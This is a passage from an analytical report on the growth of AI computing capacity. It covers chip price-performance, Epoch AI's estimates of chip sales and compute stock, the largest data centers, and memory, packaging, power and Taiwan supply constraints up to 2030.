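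The model's size probably explains much of that difference. If the "2.8T" in the name means 2.8 trillion weights, they take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, more than the 1.13 terabytes of memory in a standard server with eight H200s. The model would then have to run across several servers joined by slower links, whereas a GB200 rack connects 72 GPUs directly. Nvidia advertises a smaller advantage on a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, where it says a GB300 rack can run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as H200s.

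Neither 2.6-fold nor 4.6-fold measures the growth of computing power for every purpose. In training, a chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the model's weights, so peak arithmetic is a better guide there, though still an optimistic one. Growth in agent capacity will also slow, because chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added only 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier.

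### Which gains can repeat

Number formats have the clearest limit. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit. Even if models could work with one-bit numbers, the peak rate would probably rise only about fourfold. Epoch AI's 49% leaves out most gains from shorter formats because it adjusts for the length of the numbers. Running out of shorter formats would therefore slow the growth in useful work per dollar more than the growth Epoch AI reports.

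Specialized circuits can't produce another gain as large as the first either, because these chips are already designed mainly for matrix multiplication. Dividing the work among different chips can still bring smaller gains. A chip processing a long prompt can handle many tokens at once and needs mostly arithmetic, while a chip generating the answer needs mostly memory. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that agents' needs vary so much that operators should combine different kinds of hardware, and cites Nvidia's Rubin CPX, announced in 2025, as an early example.

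Gains from advanced packaging, the manufacturing step that joins dies and memory into one chip, can continue for longer. Adding dies raises performance per chip, but the chip also uses almost proportionally more silicon and power, so performance per dollar rises much less. Smaller dies can lower the cost by raising the yield. Faster links and more memory help more because they bring actual performance closer to the peak.

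Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, may bring a smaller gain than the last. Nvidia lists its 4-bit peak as 50,000 trillion operations per second, 3.3 times the GB300's. But Epoch AI's model predicts only 2.2 times the GB300's capacity for agents, after an eightfold increase from the H200 to the GB300. If Nvidia charged twice as much for the new chip as for the GB300, each dollar would buy 10% more of that capacity.

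Prices could also fall without any improvement in the chips. The price is the supplier's cost divided by (1 − margin), so a supplier that cut its margin from 75% to 50% would halve its price and double performance per dollar. That gain equals 1.7 years of progress at the recent pace, but a cut on that scale can happen only once. Competition may force such a cut. AMD's best chip of 2025 had 12% higher peak 16-bit performance than Nvidia's, though Del Sozzo and colleagues think Nvidia's software still protects its position. Google has also begun selling its chips to other companies.

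Most of these sources of improvement will probably contribute less than they did over the past decade. The number of transistors per dollar rose 2.5-fold in the nine years between the P100 and the GB300. If that number kept rising at the same rate but each transistor did no more work than it does now, price-performance would double about every seven years. A millionfold gain on a fixed budget would then take nearly 140 years, compared with 34 years at the recent pace of price-performance gains.

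## How fast total computing power has grown

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Less than half of that growth came from chips providing more computing power per dollar, and the rest came from buyers spending more. Other measures have grown at very different rates. In the year to November 2026, the combined performance of the supercomputers on the world's best-known list rose by 31%, while the capacity of the largest AI data center grew about fourfold.

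### Supercomputers

The TOP500 list has ranked the world's most powerful supercomputers twice a year since 1993. It ranks them by their measured speed on Linpack, a test in which each machine solves a large set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers.

The combined score of the 500 machines on the TOP500 list grew about 51% a year from June 2024 to June 2026, and then growth slowed sharply. The total rose from 8.21 exaflop/s (8.21 × 10^18 operations per second) in June 2024 (Balci, *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026*, 2026) to 14.99 in November 2025 and 18.73 in June 2026 (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2026). In the November 2026 edition it was 19.57, about 4% more than in June (Tom's Hardware, *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, 2026).

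The signs of a slowdown go back to 2025. The Next Platform (2025) counted 1.48 exaflop/s of peak performance in the machines that joined the TOP500 list that November. New machines had added about twice as much in June 2025 and nearly three times as much in November 2024. The list's total jumped by 3.7 exaflop/s in June 2026, but one Chinese machine, LineShine, supplied 2.2 of that. In November 2026 only 27 machines were new, which TOP500 (2026) calls the lowest number ever recorded. The top ten were the same as in June.

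AI supercomputers have improved much faster than the TOP500. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues (2025) compiled data on more than 500 AI supercomputers and found that the performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, performance rises about 240-fold in six years, compared with about 12-fold at the TOP500's recent annual growth of 51%. Epoch AI summarizes the same trends as performance doubling every nine months and purchase cost every 13 months. Cost therefore grew about 1.9-fold a year, so performance per dollar rose by roughly a third each year.

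The two series differ partly because they measure different arithmetic. Linpack, the TOP500 benchmark, uses 64-bit numbers, while AI developers want numbers with fewer bits. Nvidia has recently reduced its chips' 64-bit performance to make room for this lower-precision arithmetic, so a company can greatly expand its AI capacity while barely raising its potential Linpack score. The AI figures are also theoretical peaks for the leading machines, whereas the TOP500 total adds up measured results from 500 machines, many of them several years old.

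Many large machines are missing from the TOP500. Entry is voluntary, and The Next Platform notes that some owners run the test while setting up a system but don't submit the result. In ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026), the list's organizers attribute the lack of new machines to the AI boom, which has made memory and other components hard to get. They say that growth has moved to "AI factories", the very large data centers of a few American companies.

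Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data center, has far more computing power than LineShine. Tom's Hardware reports that LineShine runs 3.6 times faster when it can use shorter numbers for part of the work, which comes to about 7.9 exaflop/s. Colossus 2 has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, each of which can do about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That makes 1,500 exaflop/s, or 190 times as much. The comparison favors Colossus 2 because its figure is a theoretical peak, while LineShine's is a measurement. At 40% of its peak, Colossus 2 would still be about 75 times as fast.

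### Inferring chip sales from company accounts

Supercomputer lists miss any machine whose owner keeps it private. Counting chips as they leave the supplier avoids that problem, but chip designers don't consistently publish how many they sell. Epoch AI works back from their revenue instead:

chips sold = revenue × share of revenue from that chip / average price

Epoch AI estimates how many of each chip Nvidia has sold from the revenue Nvidia reports for data-center computing. It divides that revenue among the chips using executives' remarks, news reports and analysts' estimates, then divides each chip's share by its price. For example, it estimates that Nvidia sold about 260,000 H100s in the third quarter of 2023, with a 90% interval of 219,000 to 307,000. At $25,000 each, 260,000 H100s would have brought in $6.5 billion.

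The division among chips is the hardest part to estimate because sales of old and new generations overlap. Nvidia's switch from its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, to Blackwell was supposedly "nearly complete" by April 2025, yet Hopper sales rose the next quarter.

Google keeps most of its TPUs for its own data centers, so it has no comparable sales figure. Epoch AI instead estimates the number of TPUs from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. Epoch AI is least sure about Amazon's chips, for which it has only indirect evidence and a minimum number inferred from known data centers. Epoch AI's January 2026 data list exactly 125,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips for each of the first three quarters of 2024, presumably because Epoch AI spread one larger estimate evenly over the period.

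Most of Epoch AI's intervals extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. Growth rates can be more reliable than that, because a constant error cancels out. If Epoch AI always assumed prices 20% too high, it would undercount the chips in every quarter by the same proportion and still get the growth rate right. Errors that change over time distort the growth rate. If customers began to receive larger discounts and Epoch AI didn't lower its assumed price, it would miss some of the additional chips and underestimate growth.

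### Why the estimate fell from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity was growing 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. On October 29 it published a figure of 2.5-fold a year, which means doubling every nine months.

The two estimates cover different periods. The first came from a single trend fitted to quarterly sales since 2022, as quoted by Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. The second starts in 2024. Epoch AI now puts growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold, when companies rushed to buy the new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years at 2.5-fold gives an average of

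(6 × 2.5 × 2.5)^(1/3) ≈ 3.3

The January data already showed growth slowing. Nvidia's and Google's chips added about 91,000 H100-equivalents of capacity in the last quarter of 2022 and 534,000 a year later, a 5.9-fold increase. (The 2022 figure leaves out part of Google's quarter, so true growth was slightly lower.) Between the third quarters of 2023 and 2024, quarterly additions grew only 2.6-fold, from 394,000 to just over a million.

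A change in coverage may also have inflated the earlier estimate. Epoch AI's data on AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin in 2024, and in the first quarter of that year the three companies added a third to the total for Nvidia and Google. They had sold chips before then, so a trend fitted to data from before and after the change counts some existing sales as growth, unless Epoch AI corrected for it.

The lower rate, 2.5-fold a year, is therefore the better guide to the present. It is also in line with earlier growth. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019, except in 2023. If advanced AI needs a million times more computing power, the revision lengthens the wait from about 11.6 years at 3.3-fold growth to about 15.1 years at 2.5-fold.

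Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find the evidence statistically significant. A modest slowdown would be hard to detect. If annual growth fell from 2.5-fold to 2.2-fold, capacity sold per quarter would be only about 6% lower after six months, far less than the uncertainty in a typical estimate. The timing of new products also makes the trend harder to judge, because most buyers had already moved to Blackwell and Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its next generation, Rubin, in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

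By contrast, Epoch AI estimated on November 4 that Broadcom had shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. Because the newer chips were more powerful, the capacity shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. That was more than the capacity of all the Nvidia and Google chips in Epoch AI's data for 2022 and 2023 combined. A single quarter is weak evidence of a trend, though, especially during a change of chip model.

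### The size of the compute stock

By the end of 2025 the world's AI chips had a combined capacity of about 20 million H100-equivalents. This figure combines Epoch AI's sales data with its estimate of growth in 2025. The January sales data add up to about 5 million H100-equivalents from the start of 2022 to September 2024. Adding sales from the last quarter of 2024 brings the total to about 6.8 million, assuming that AMD, Amazon and Huawei sold as much as in the quarter before. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which gives about 20 million.

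Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which accompanied the first release of the sales data in January 2026, gave the total only as more than 15 million. The higher number fits the pace of sales late in 2025. Epoch AI's spending and price-performance figures imply that chips sold in the last quarter of that year had a capacity of about 5.4 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than buyers had added in the 33 months to September 2024.

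The stock was probably about 31 million by the middle of 2026. If it grew steadily through 2025, it was near 12 million in the middle of that year, and Epoch AI estimates that 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold over the next twelve months. That growth is slower than the tripling in 2025, as expected after a surge, because the stock's growth falls toward the 2.5-fold growth of new capacity.

ITPro reports that the 96 data centers Epoch AI tracked in November 2026 had a combined capacity of 15.8 million H100-equivalents, about half of the estimated stock for mid-2026. The remaining chips are in smaller or unidentified sites, or are not yet installed because they lack a building and power.

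### The largest data centers

The record for a single site has grown faster than the total. Cottier (2026), in *Largest AI Data Center*, found that it had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold a year. Five companies' sites have held the record at some point, and Epoch AI gives their capacity in H100-equivalents:

| Date | Largest site | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 80,000 |
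| September 2024 | SpaceXAI, Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | SpaceXAI, Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft, Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| March 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta, Prometheus | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | SpaceXAI, Colossus 2 | 1,500,000 |

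Cottier's finding dates from June 2026, before Colossus 2 took the lead. Extending the trend to November gives about 1.35 million, so the new record is slightly above the trend.

The next records will probably come more slowly. The largest site now planned, Meta's Hyperion, should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, compared with about 5.2 million if the trend held. That three- or four-month delay is small but hard to make up. Epoch AI finds that a one-gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, so a project started today would not be ready in time. Companies could still expand a site already under construction, or reveal one that Epoch AI has missed.

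The largest site's share of the world's AI computing capacity has grown. In September 2024 Colossus 1 had about 2% of all the capacity sold since the start of 2022. Colossus 2 now has a little over 3%, if that total has kept growing 2.5-fold a year since the middle of 2026. This supports the inevitability argument's assumption that somebody will bring enough compute together for one project. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The Huawei data center that Epoch AI examined in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

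Training compute has grown faster still, about fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020. Developers achieved this by using more and better chips and by training for longer. New capacity grows only 2.5-fold a year, so the share of it used by one leading training run doubles each year. That cannot go on for long, because a share of 1% would reach 100% in less than seven years.

### Spending multiplied by price-performance

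The growth of new capacity should equal the growth of spending multiplied by the growth of price-performance. Spending can be checked against the capital expenditure, or capex, of the largest cloud companies, which buy most AI chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* includes the finding that their capex had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Spread over a little less than three years, that is growth of about 65% to 70% a year. Taking the higher figure, and the 49% annual gain in price-performance,

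1.70 × 1.49 = 2.53

The result is close to Epoch AI's figure of 2.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where growth factors add instead of multiplying, spending contributed 57% of the growth and price-performance 43%. Spending contributed more, about 70%, for the AI supercomputers of 2019 to 2025, whose cost grew 1.9-fold a year while their performance grew 2.5-fold.

The agreement is only a rough check, because capex pays for land, buildings, power equipment and ordinary servers as well as chips. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, put AI servers at 55% of Microsoft's capex in 2024, 42% of Google's and 33% of Amazon's, and expected all three shares to rise. If chips' share of capex rises from 40% to 50% over two years while capex grows 70% a year, spending on chips grows 90% a year and the calculation gives 2.8-fold instead of 2.5-fold.

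A smaller mismatch is that capex is in ordinary dollars, while the 49% figure is adjusted for inflation. Without the adjustment, price-performance grew 45% a year, which lowers the product to 2.47. The check is also only partly independent, because Epoch AI derives price-performance from the same sales data as new capacity, leaving capex as the only new evidence.

Epoch AI's own figures for chip spending avoid most of these problems, and they show how much the contributions of better chips and extra spending vary from year to year. In 2025, better chips contributed more. The long-run split averages years when buyers were waiting for a new generation of chips and years when they were switching to it.

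### AI chips and all other computing

These estimates cover only AI chips, but the first premise of the inevitability argument is about the world's total compute. That total also includes phones, personal computers and ordinary servers, whose capacity has probably grown more slowly. The TOP500 is an imperfect proxy for these machines because it is a tiny sample of the world's computers and more than half of its systems now use accelerators such as GPUs. It does, however, reflect demand for general scientific computing. Its total computing power grew about 1.5-fold a year between June 2024 and June 2026.

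The growth factor of the combined total is an average of the two, weighted by each part's current size:

growth of total = AI share × AI growth + other share × other growth

If AI chips start with 10% of all computing capacity and grow 2.5-fold a year while everything else grows 1.5-fold, the total at first grows only 1.6-fold a year. After five years, AI chips have about 59% of the capacity and the total grows 2.1-fold a year. The 10% is an invented figure, but whatever the starting share, the total's growth rate rises toward that of AI chips as long as they keep growing faster.

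For the threshold calculation, the total computing power of AI chips is a better measure of what is available than the total for every computer in the world, because advanced AI would need suitable hardware. A billion phones together have a lot of computing power, but a developer could not easily train a large model on them because the chips in a training run constantly exchange data.

### A forecast from 2025

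Dean's *Compute Forecast* offers a rare chance to test a prediction about the compute stock. He published it in April 2025 as a supplement to AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress. He expected the stock to grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. This growth would combine a 1.35-fold annual gain in performance per unit of chip area with a 1.65-fold annual increase in the area produced.

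| | Dean's figures | Estimate from Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2024 | 8.5 million | About 6.8 million |
| Growth in 2025 | 2.1-fold | About 3-fold |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million | About 20 million |
| Stock in mid-2026 | About 27 million | About 31 million |

Dean's forecast for the end of 2025 was only about 10% too low, partly because he started from a higher stock than Epoch AI's data imply but expected slower growth, and the two differences offset each other. Dean also left out chips less than about a quarter as efficient as an H100, while Epoch AI counts only chips from the major designers, so a gap of 10% or 15% between their totals means little.

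The stock tripled in 2025 and grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, both faster than Dean expected. It was about 31 million in mid-2026 and would reach the 100 million he forecast for the end of 2027 on time even if growth slowed to 2.2-fold a year. At 2.5-fold a year, it would get there in the autumn of 2027, a few months early.

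## Whether chips, memory and power can keep up

In 2025, chip factories could have made many more AI processors than they did. Epoch AI estimated in March 2026 that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used only about 12% of the world's output of advanced processor dies that year. They used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging capacity, which suggests that memory and packaging were the main limits on production.

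TSMC prints the processor dies for an AI chip about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. About eight weeks later, it joins them to stacks of memory, which come mostly from SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. The finished chip then needs a server, a building and electricity. A shortage at any of these steps limits how much AI computing power can be put into use.

### Processor dies and the machines that print them

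Epoch AI estimated the supply of processor dies from TSMC's revenue and wafer prices, then used chip sales, die sizes and yields to estimate the share AI chips needed. Wafer prices and yields are private, so the 12% share is uncertain. But even if the true share were twice as high, AI chip designers could get far more dies by outbidding the makers of phones and laptops. In 2023 Apple alone took about 90% of TSMC's 3-nanometer output, according to Epoch AI's August 2024 report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*.

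That room will probably run out around the end of the decade. New computing capacity is growing 2.5-fold a year. If performance per unit of chip area improves 1.35-fold a year, as Dean assumed in his compute forecast, the area of silicon in AI chips has to grow 1.85-fold. In 2024 Epoch AI expected the world's output of leading-edge wafers to grow by only 5% to 20% a year. If g is that growth as a factor, AI chips would need all of the output after

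ln(1 / 0.12) / ln(1.85 / g) years

This comes to between 3.7 and 4.9 years, or 2029 to 2030 counting from 2025. Phone makers will not give up all their wafers, so the shortage should start earlier.

After that, AI chip production could grow only as fast as the factories do. With 5% more wafers a year and 1.35 times the performance per unit of area, new computing capacity would grow 1.4-fold a year, the old pace of Moore's Law. With 20% more wafers, it would grow 1.6-fold. Epoch AI estimated that TSMC could expand its wafer capacity by 27% a year if it raised its investment by 50% a year, but that would give only 1.7-fold growth.

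New leading-edge factories also need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. As long as AI chips can take wafers from other products, a shortage of these machines hurts AI less than it hurts those products. It will hurt AI much more once AI chips use most of the factories' output.

### Packaging

Packaging has less room of this kind because AI chips already use nearly all the capacity, but TSMC has expanded it quickly. Epoch AI estimated that TSMC's main packaging process, CoWoS, could handle 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Based on the midpoints, capacity grew about 2.6-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025. Epoch AI relied on industry analysts because TSMC doesn't publish these numbers.

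When AI designers buy more than 90% of a component's supply, they can't get much more by outbidding other customers. But that share doesn't prove that the component is scarce. HBM and CoWoS have few other uses, so AI designers would buy most of the supply even during a glut.

Judging by costs, memory seems to have become a tighter constraint than packaging. According to Epoch AI, memory rose from 52% to 63% of designers' spending on AI chip components between the start of 2024 and the end of 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. Part of the rise may be because designers put more memory in each chip.

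### The memory shortage

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* quotes a Micron executive who in December 2025 called the gap between supply and demand the largest in 25 years in the industry. The gap has not closed since, and in October 2026 SK hynix (2026) said it expected demand to exceed supply through 2030. The company also reported an operating margin of 80%. Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026) reports that its prices for DRAM, the ordinary working memory from which manufacturers build HBM, rose by more than 25% in one quarter.

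On SK hynix's earnings call, managers said that customers wanted more than twice what the company could supply. They also described its DRAM and HBM as "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). But that includes orders still under negotiation, and signed long-term contracts cover only a little over half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028.

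Samsung has already allocated all the high-bandwidth memory it plans to make in 2027, and large customers are asking for more, according to Dir.bg's *Samsung предупреди за още по-тежък недостиг на памети през 2027 г* (2026). The company plans to raise its capital spending by 62% in 2026, to $63 billion, with more than 90% of it going to semiconductors.

SK hynix will also invest more, at least 40 trillion won (about $30 billion) in 2026, up from roughly 30 trillion in 2025, according to Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026). Its M15X plant should reach full production by the end of 2026, and it is preparing its first factory at Yongin. But one of its new plants, a $13 billion project, is not expected to start operating until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* (2026).

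Memory production will grow more slowly than the number of factories. Jaejoong Kim, a Samsung executive, said the next generations of HBM will have larger dies and more metal layers, according to CNews's *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). Fewer large dies fit on each wafer. Manufacturers have also been converting ordinary DRAM production lines to HBM, which has raised the price of memory for phones and laptops.

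That conversion has a limit too. SK hynix expects manufacturers to be able to meet about 25% more DRAM demand in 2027 than in 2026, according to *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn's account of the company's earnings call. If that growth rate continued while new AI capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, and each unit of capacity needed as much memory as before, AI's share of all DRAM would have to double every year, rising from one-eighth to 100% in three years.

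Chip designers are already using less memory per chip. SK hynix's managers said that some customers were switching from 12-layer memory stacks to eight-layer ones so that they could build more AI chips. The same number of memory dies makes 1.5 times as many of the shorter stacks. Peak computing capacity can therefore keep growing when memory is scarce, but chips with less memory will handle long conversations and large models less well.

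Memory makers have a financial interest in predicting long shortages. TechRadar's *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix* (2026) points out that they need to reassure investors that the boom isn't a bubble. Investors are not fully convinced, since SK hynix's shares were still at about half their mid-year peak after the October results. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS, Howell (2026) also warns that overcapacity could follow. If the shortage ended and memory prices halved, the components of an AI chip would cost nearly a third less.

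The memory shortage will cap AI computing only if supply stops growing. If AI companies could get half the memory they wanted every year, they would stay one doubling behind, a delay of nine months at the recent pace. But if supply grew more slowly than demand, the gap would widen each year and AI computing could grow only as fast as the memory supply.

### From finished chip to working data center

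Constructing data centers has not been the slowest part of expanding computing capacity. Epoch AI (2025) tracked large American sites from the start of construction, using satellite images, permits and company statements, and estimated that a gigawatt-scale data center takes two years or less to build.

The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, a company that starts building today and wants the record in two years must plan a site with about five times the power capacity of the current record holder. It has to secure land, equipment and electricity before it knows whether customers will want that much computing.

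The electricity often takes longer to arrange than the building. In 2024 Epoch AI gave these typical times for the United States:

- up to two years for delivery of a large transformer, which converts power to the voltage a site needs
- under two years to build a gas or solar plant
- about five years in the queue to connect a new power plant to the grid
- about ten years to complete a transmission line

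Developers can avoid some of the delay by generating power on site or building next to an existing plant. Amazon has a contract for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant beside one of its campuses in Pennsylvania. Two utilities opposed the full amount because they thought Amazon would avoid its share of the grid's costs. Few plants could support a much larger arrangement. At least 27 US plants have a capacity above 2.5 gigawatts, but much of their output is probably already committed to other customers.

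A new gas plant on site avoids the queue but needs turbines. Only a few companies make large ones, and by 2025 the wait for a new order was several years. Price is a smaller obstacle. Epoch AI estimated that if AI developers had to pay to build and run all the power plants they needed, their hardware costs would rise by only about 20%. That share would reach about 40% by 2030, because chips were getting cheaper per operation faster than they were becoming more energy-efficient.

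Some limits are local. A pause on grid approvals in Texas, for example, delays projects there that still need a connection, but developers can move them to another state or country. Such pauses would noticeably slow growth in the world's total computing power only if many places imposed them at once.

If power and buildings fall behind, chips sit unused in warehouses, and their owners eventually order fewer. Ganglani reports that such fears, along with doubts about returns, had already pulled down AI-related shares by October 2026.

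### How much electricity the trend needs

The power that AI chips need grows at the rate of their computing capacity divided by the rate at which they become more efficient. Epoch AI describes leading chips as getting about 40% more efficient each year, but also as doubling in efficiency every 2.7 years, which would be only 29% a year. A rate of 34% lies between the two and gives

growth in power = 2.5 / 1.34 ≈ 1.9-fold a year

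Individual data centers show a similar pattern. The record for computing capacity at a single site has grown about 3.3-fold a year and the record for power about 2.3-fold, so computing per watt has risen about 1.4-fold a year.

By late 2025 the world's AI data centers had about as much power capacity as New York State uses at its peak, or roughly 30 gigawatts. Continuing at the same pace would require the following:

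| End of year | AI power capacity | Added during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 30 GW | |
| 2026 | 56 GW | 26 GW |
| 2027 | 104 GW | 48 GW |
| 2028 | 195 GW | 90 GW |
| 2029 | 363 GW | 169 GW |
| 2030 | 680 GW | 315 GW |

The first additions of power capacity needed are large but have precedents. Between 2000 and 2010, the United States alone added an average of 25 gigawatts of gas power a year. 董 reports that SK hynix's managers expect the power capacity secured by large cloud companies to more than double in 2027, which would be enough for that year. But the addition needed in 2030 is more than 12 times that US average.

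The International Energy Agency projects that all the world's data centers, including those that don't run AI, will use about 950 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030. That is an average of 108 gigawatts. Data centers don't run at full power all the time. If AI sites average 60% of their capacity, the figure Epoch AI gives for data centers served by one large utility in Virginia, then 680 gigawatts of capacity would use

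680 GW × 0.6 × 8,760 hours ≈ 3,600 TWh a year

This is nearly four times the agency's projection for all data centers and about 85% of the electricity the United States produced in 2023. AI would be using electricity at a rate of 950 TWh a year by late 2028.

The projection could be too low. If it is right, and AI uses two-thirds of the total, AI's electricity use can grow only about 1.3-fold a year from its level in late 2025. For computing capacity to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, chips' performance per watt would have to rise 1.9-fold a year. It has never risen that fast for long. From the P100 to the GB300, 16-bit performance per watt rose about 1.4-fold a year.

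Growth in computing capacity would therefore probably have to slow. At the usual gain in efficiency, capacity could grow 1.8-fold a year, doubling about every 15 months instead of every nine. Closing a millionfold shortfall would then take about 24 years instead of 15.

Even if the power supply stopped growing, computing capacity would keep growing at first, because owners could replace old chips with more efficient ones. Nvidia's B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 from 2020. With efficiency rising 34% a year and power fixed, capacity would double every 2.4 years.

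Limited power and limited chip efficiency together cap how far computing capacity can grow. The world produces roughly 30,000 TWh of electricity a year, about 190 times what AI data centers would use in a year at their late-2025 capacity. If AI used all of it and chips became 50 to 1,000 times more efficient, the range Ho and colleagues estimated as the limit for ordinary silicon, computing capacity would rise about 10,000-fold to 190,000-fold. That would cover a thousandfold shortfall but not a millionfold one. Closing a millionfold shortfall would require far more electricity, a different kind of computer or methods that need less computing.

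### Epoch AI's ceilings from 2024

In its August 2024 report, Epoch AI examined how large a single training run could be by 2030. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year, and six more years at that pace would bring it to 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used. Epoch AI compared that figure with four possible limits. For power and chips, it forecast the total supply, estimated the share one company could get, and calculated how many operations the company could perform with that share in two to nine months.

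For example, it expected American AI data centers to have about 30 gigawatts by 2030. If the largest company had a third of that and used 80% of its share for one training run, the run would get about 8 gigawatts. Epoch AI gave wide ranges for the number of operations each limit would allow:

| Limit | Largest training run by 2030 | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | AI's power capacity has grown much faster than forecast |
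| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | Production has grown within the forecast range |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | Still very uncertain |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | Larger groups of directly linked chips have eased the problem |

Power has constrained AI less than the report assumed. It projected that AI's power capacity in the United States would grow about 47% a year from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023, which would make it about 6.5 gigawatts by the end of 2025. The United States had about 20 gigawatts by late 2025, assuming its share of the world's AI power matched its share of AI computing. The two figures come from different methods, and the later one may count some chips not yet installed, but these differences are too small to explain the whole gap.

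The forecast for chips has held up well. Epoch AI expected the number of dies to grow by 30% to 100% a year and the performance of each chip by 44%. Together, these rates imply that new capacity would grow 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold a year, and it has actually grown about 2.5-fold a year.

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, about 13 times the capacity of Colossus 2. If the largest site's capacity keeps growing as fast as it has since 2024, one site would have that much in early 2029. Known construction plans are slightly slower, but a company could link several sites. According to the report's calculations, communication between distant data centers was unlikely to be the main obstacle.

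The limit on training data is harder to check. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens of text, more than 30 times as many as the largest known training dataset. Developers usually enlarge a model and its dataset together, so 30 times more data allows about 900 times more training compute. That would fall somewhat short of the 2030 target. Images, video and AI-generated text could raise the limit, but nobody knows by how much. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* argues that human-written text will run out around the end of the decade, about when training compute starts to grow three to four times more slowly.

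Latency is the time that data takes to pass through a model and between its chips. A model trains on one batch of data after another, and each batch has to go through the model's layers in order, so

shortest training time = batches × layers × shortest time per layer

Adding chips doesn't shorten this sequence. Larger models have more layers and train on more data, so beyond some size a training run would take too long no matter how many chips it used. Larger batches help up to a point. Epoch AI's 2024 calculations assumed servers with eight directly connected chips, and it also suggested connecting more. Nvidia's GB200 racks now connect 72.

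Epoch AI expected power to become the first limit on training runs by 2030, followed by chip production. Packaging and memory limited chip production in 2025, but those limits could ease before the end of the decade while power gets tighter. A later Epoch AI forecast, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, projects that the leading AI supercomputer in June 2030 will need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts, with power the most likely obstacle. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still finds that growth can continue through the decade, but lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons it might not.

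### A sudden loss of production in Taiwan

All of this assumes that the factories keep running. Epoch AI notes that TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips and has most of its plants in Taiwan. A war, a blockade or a severe earthquake could stop most of the world's production of these chips at once. TSMC is building factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany, and Samsung plans to open one in Taylor, Texas, in 2027. Huawei has a separate supply chain because of American export controls, but it accounted for only about 6% of AI chips in 2025.

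A halt in production at TSMC would affect buyers within months. If its wafer factories stopped but its packaging plants kept working, the dies already in production would last about 16 weeks at most. If packaging stopped too, chips already past that step would keep shipments going for about eight weeks. Existing data centers would continue to run, and most of their chips would last for several more years.

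The length of the setback would depend on the damage. If production stopped for a year and then resumed at its old level, growth in computing would be delayed by about a year. If the world permanently lost 90% of its production, the remaining output would need to grow tenfold to recover, which would take two and a half years even at the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year. Rebuilding would probably take much longer, because the recent rate depends partly on better chip designs and on taking wafers from other products. New factories would also need machines and experienced engineers, many of whom work in Taiwan.

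## Whether the growth can keep being paid for

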